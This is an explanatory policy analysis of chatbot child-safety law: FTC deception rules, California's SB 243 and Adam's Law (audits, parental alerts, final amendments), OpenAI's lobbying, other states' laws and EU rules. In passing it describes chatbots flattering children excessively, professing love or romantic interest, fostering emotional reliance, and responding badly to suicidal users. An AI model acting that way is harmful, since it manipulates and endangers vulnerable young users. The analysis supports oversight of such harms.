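US federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the law by advertising a safeguard it has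 never tested.

The FTC has already applied these rules to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. Under a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The eight states that recently sued OpenAI make a similar charge about safety, which they still have to prove.

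A parent who linked accounts because OpenAI said it "will contact parents" has a stronger deception claim than one who read that parents "may be notified" and that alerts can miss some concerns. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, and it can't require a company that promises nothing to add a safeguard.

### California's first chatbot law

California's first companion-chatbot law, which CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) dates to 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. EPIC, a privacy organisation, lists three additional duties for users a company knows are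 minors: a disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, a break reminder every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

From July 2027, chatbot companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. These will be the first regular figures on users in crisis that a US law has required such companies to report. A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a rise could mean better detection, more users in crisis or more helplines shown to people who don't need them.

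People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, plus legal fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. They would have to connect the injury to something the law required, so a company with a sound protocol might not have broken the law if its chatbot gave one terrible reply.

Newsday reported that OpenAI praised SB 243, while Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure had weakened it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he objected to preventing young people from using AI altogether and promised to work on a new bill building on SB 243.

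### Adam's Law

That bill became SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs considerably from the drafts, so some descriptions of the bill are now wrong.

| Date | What begins |
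|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, public safety policies, crisis protocols and default limits for children |
| 1 January 2028 | A state system for complaints about chatbots, and the deadline for companies' first tests of whether families can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of existing chatbots from larger companies |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for companies with annual revenue under $500 million |

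Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that allows under-18s to use it must assess the risk that it will cause them physical, financial or severe psychological harm, intrude on their privacy or unlawfully discriminate against them. The company must describe its tests and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The law doesn't require the company to publish this assessment, but parents will get a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of how the chatbot prevents harm, how the company identifies children and how it responds to a crisis.

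By default, children may chat for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a linked parent can change those limits. Based on OpenAI's usage figures, most teenagers would probably never notice the limits. They would affect the small group of heavy users, whose long conversations are where safeguards work worst.

Adam's Law turns several of OpenAI's published rules into legal duties. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one transcript of ChatGPT telling a 14-year-old that it loves her would not prove a violation. Prosecutors would also need to know how often this happens and what the company did to prevent it.

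Adam's Law contains no general duty of care. An August draft would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which could have covered unlisted dangers. Families can still bring negligence and product liability claims like the Raines', because the law leaves other legal duties in place.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left the time limits off for 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings or other safeguards. Emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. This right to sue does not cover a missing risk assessment or audit.

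#### The audit rules

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law that requires companion-chatbot companies to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Companies must repeat the audit every two years, and also before releasing a substantial change if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

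The law contains two versions of its audit section. The shorter version applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 will. The shorter version omits detailed rules on the auditor's independence and a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before Adam's Law, together with SB 813, which Ramos describes as a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

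AB 1405 has its own independence rules, but they may take effect too late for the first audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to open a register of AI auditors, and the law bars unregistered auditors from this work only from that date. The first child safety audits are due by the same date. A company that finishes in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor to whom neither set of detailed rules applies, though Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor". The state could close most of this gap by opening the register early and urging companies to use it.

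### What the law would reveal about a parental alert

When a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT, "I don't think I'll be here next week," Adam's Law requires OpenAI to act if it "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The company can either notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Padilla's office described the bill as requiring notice to a parent in such cases, but the final text lets the company choose. Eichen and Leong (2026) read it the same way in *Adam's Law*.

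The law requires a company to try to tell a parent only after it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI could therefore withdraw its parental alerts, provide a button that calls 988, and still comply with this part of the law. If it kept advertising the alerts after withdrawing them, deception law would apply.

The word "determines" matters as much as the choice of response. If the classifier mislabels the girl's message as holiday news, the company has not determined anything, so this duty does not arise. Her family might still argue that the crisis protocol was inadequate.

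An auditor is entitled to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. For parental alerts, that should include the crisis protocol, the reviewers' instructions, the tests of the alert system, the alert logs and an explanation of any significant departure from the law. The company could plausibly argue that "documentation" doesn't cover samples of real conversations, which an auditor would need to find the cases the classifier missed.

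The law's record-keeping rules have a similar gap. If a company notifies a parent about a threat, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. If it connects the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, this rule doesn't require it to keep anything. It also has no specific duty to keep conversations that its classifier never flagged, so auditors will most easily get records of alerts that worked.

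Within 90 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a "high-level summary" of it online. It might say something like this (an invented example):

> The auditor found that the company maintains a documented crisis response protocol, tests it regularly and followed it during the audit period, with no material deviations.

The auditor must report whether the company established and followed policies for complying with the law, and describe how it tested its safeguards. The auditor does not have to estimate how many children those safeguards missed, so the report could be accurate even if a classifier missed half the teenagers in crisis.

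The company will write a longer summary for California's attorney general, and one of its officers will confirm that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can request the full report "for cause", but the company may black out trade secrets and private information. The report stays confidential, although the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. Parents and researchers have no right to see it. The legislature could have required the public summary to include the number of alerts sent and an estimate of the share missed, since neither figure would help a competitor copy the classifier.

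### What changed in the last negotiations

LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records the last amendments on 28 August, three days before the final votes. CalMatters (2026) has the successive texts, which show how much the bill changed that day:

| | Before 28 August | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | No unreasonable risk of harm to minors | None |
| Alerts to linked parents | Within 12 hours, if the company knew or should have known of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable after the company determines there is an imminent threat, or a crisis-line connection instead |
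| First audit | By 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Full audit report | Auditor sends it to the attorney general | Attorney general can request it for cause |
| Researchers | A category of "qualified researchers" | No such category or right of access |
| Punitive damages for families | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Expressing emotional attachment to a child | On the list of behaviour to prevent | Removed from the list |
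| Children's conversations | Keep all of them for as long as the chatbot is available, plus 10 years | Keep certain records of self-harm risk for at least three years |

Some of these cuts improved the bill. Storing every child's conversations for more than a decade would have created an enormous collection of private information that could be stolen. A duty to alert parents to any conversation "related to" suicide could have covered a student's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Limiting alerts to serious threats was reasonable, but making them optional even then is much harder to defend.

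Researchers lost a possible way to get evidence. An April draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers and write standards for auditors. It would also have required an annual public report on the audits. Any of these could have let outsiders compare companies, which they can't do with summaries that each company writes itself.

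#### Why OpenAI supported the law

OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is dated 28 August, the day of the last amendments (OpenAI, 2026). O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, also praised the bill in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, published on the day of the final votes. She welcomed its combination of protections with continued access to useful tools, its recognition that "AI is not social media", and its protection of responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature.

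OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. That is a good reason for the safety summaries OpenAI already uses, but the law's earlier draft also allowed companies to use information needed for a child's safety. The bigger change in the final law lets companies turn on general memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective protections against its risks. This also helps OpenAI keep a popular feature.

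OpenAI probably gave up little by supporting the bill. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before it wrote to Newsom, so it had already built much of what the law requires. It had also accepted audits in principle. *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, listed "auditing provisions" among the safeguards in an earlier proposal that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had agreed on.

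Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that by 2026 OpenAI was helping to write state rules, a year after arguing that such rules would cause confusion and cost too much to follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. Anthropic secured an exemption from most of Adam's Law because the company bars users under 18, but it must still check ages and publish how it does so.

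OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom in the week of the last amendments, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. The timing of OpenAI's letter is consistent with the company waiting for changes it wanted, but doesn't show which company asked for which change.

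### Other states

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| | California | The other 11 states |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for children from July 2027 | All, with different rules on when and how often |
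| Crisis protocol | Yes | All; Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Reporting | Annual referral figures from July 2027 | Some states require companies to publish their protocols |
| Independent audit | Larger companies, by 2029 | None |
| Private suits | Yes, under both laws | Varies; New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general |

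Oregon's crisis rules are stricter than California's in one respect. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a helpline number, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot should intervene further. A chatbot that only repeated the number would probably not comply.

Connecticut goes further on minors by prohibiting companies from offering them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Language models are probabilistic, so almost any of them could occasionally give a harmful reply. Read literally, the rule could prevent companies from offering most companion chatbots to minors, whereas California's standard of reasonable measures allows for some failures.

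### European rules

In Europe, ChatGPT could face audits that are much more public. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But the duties begin only four months after the European Commission designates a service, and at the end of 2025 the Commission, which publishes a list of designated services, was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

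Every year, a designated service must assess its risks, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit. It must publish the audit report, leaving out confidential information. Approved researchers can get access to internal data through a national regulator. Under Adam's Law, larger companies need an audit only every two years, the public gets only a summary, and researchers get no access. But a designation based on ChatGPT's search feature might not cover private conversations or parental alerts, so it might not help an auditor investigate a missed crisis.

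The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots of every size. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. Testers can easily check this, but a companion app could comply with one line of text and still respond terribly to a suicidal user. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Enforcing that ban takes much more evidence than enforcing the disclosure rule.

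### The case against these laws

Adam's Law requires a company either to determine every user's age, including adults', or to give everyone the children's protections. Supporters point out that California's system for sharing ages tells an app only whether someone is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17 or an adult. This is much less intrusive than sending a passport to each chatbot company.

But Eichen and Leong note that the system mostly works for apps. People who use a chatbot through a web browser may need to show identification or have software estimate their age from their face. The draft state rules also allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, and companies should offer those wherever they can. Giving everyone the children's protections would avoid age checks, but adults would then face the children's time limits until the company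 knew they were adults.

Free-speech objections are harder to assess because the courts have barely begun to consider them. A ban on "excessive praise or flattery" regulates what a chatbot says, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as excessive. Supporters can answer that the law regulates how a company designs a product for children. The law also explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. In May 2025, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That ruling doesn't settle whether a state can forbid particular kinds of reply. The rule on flattery looks more vulnerable than the requirement for a crisis protocol.

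Business groups objected mainly to the cost. CalChamber (2026) called the March draft an important step but opposed it unless legislators changed it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded industry groups' complaints about burdensome rules, overlap with SB 243, and disproportionate costs for startups. Legislators removed the overlapping rules for minors, let one audit cover several similar chatbots, and exempted companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032.

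That exemption is too generous. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost a company just under the threshold about 0.1% of its revenue. Character.AI is presumably exempt, and many of the smaller companion apps probably are too. These products did far worse than ChatGPT in MIRROR-Eval. A lower threshold, with simpler audits for small companies, would put more scrutiny on the products that seem most dangerous.

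The legislature said audits needed to be confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. Confidentiality may also make staff more willing to show an auditor their failures. But parents must then rely on the attorney general to notice a problem in the company's own summary and find cause to ask for more. Publishing the report with confidential passages removed, as Europe does, would protect most of the same information.

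Companies can also avoid a law by staying outside its definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship across conversations, whatever the company calls them. Eichen and Leong think this probably includes some general assistants, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may remain unsure which products it covers. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid much of this uncertainty by covering chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. This approach is better because a teenager in crisis may confide in a homework assistant as readily as in a companion app.
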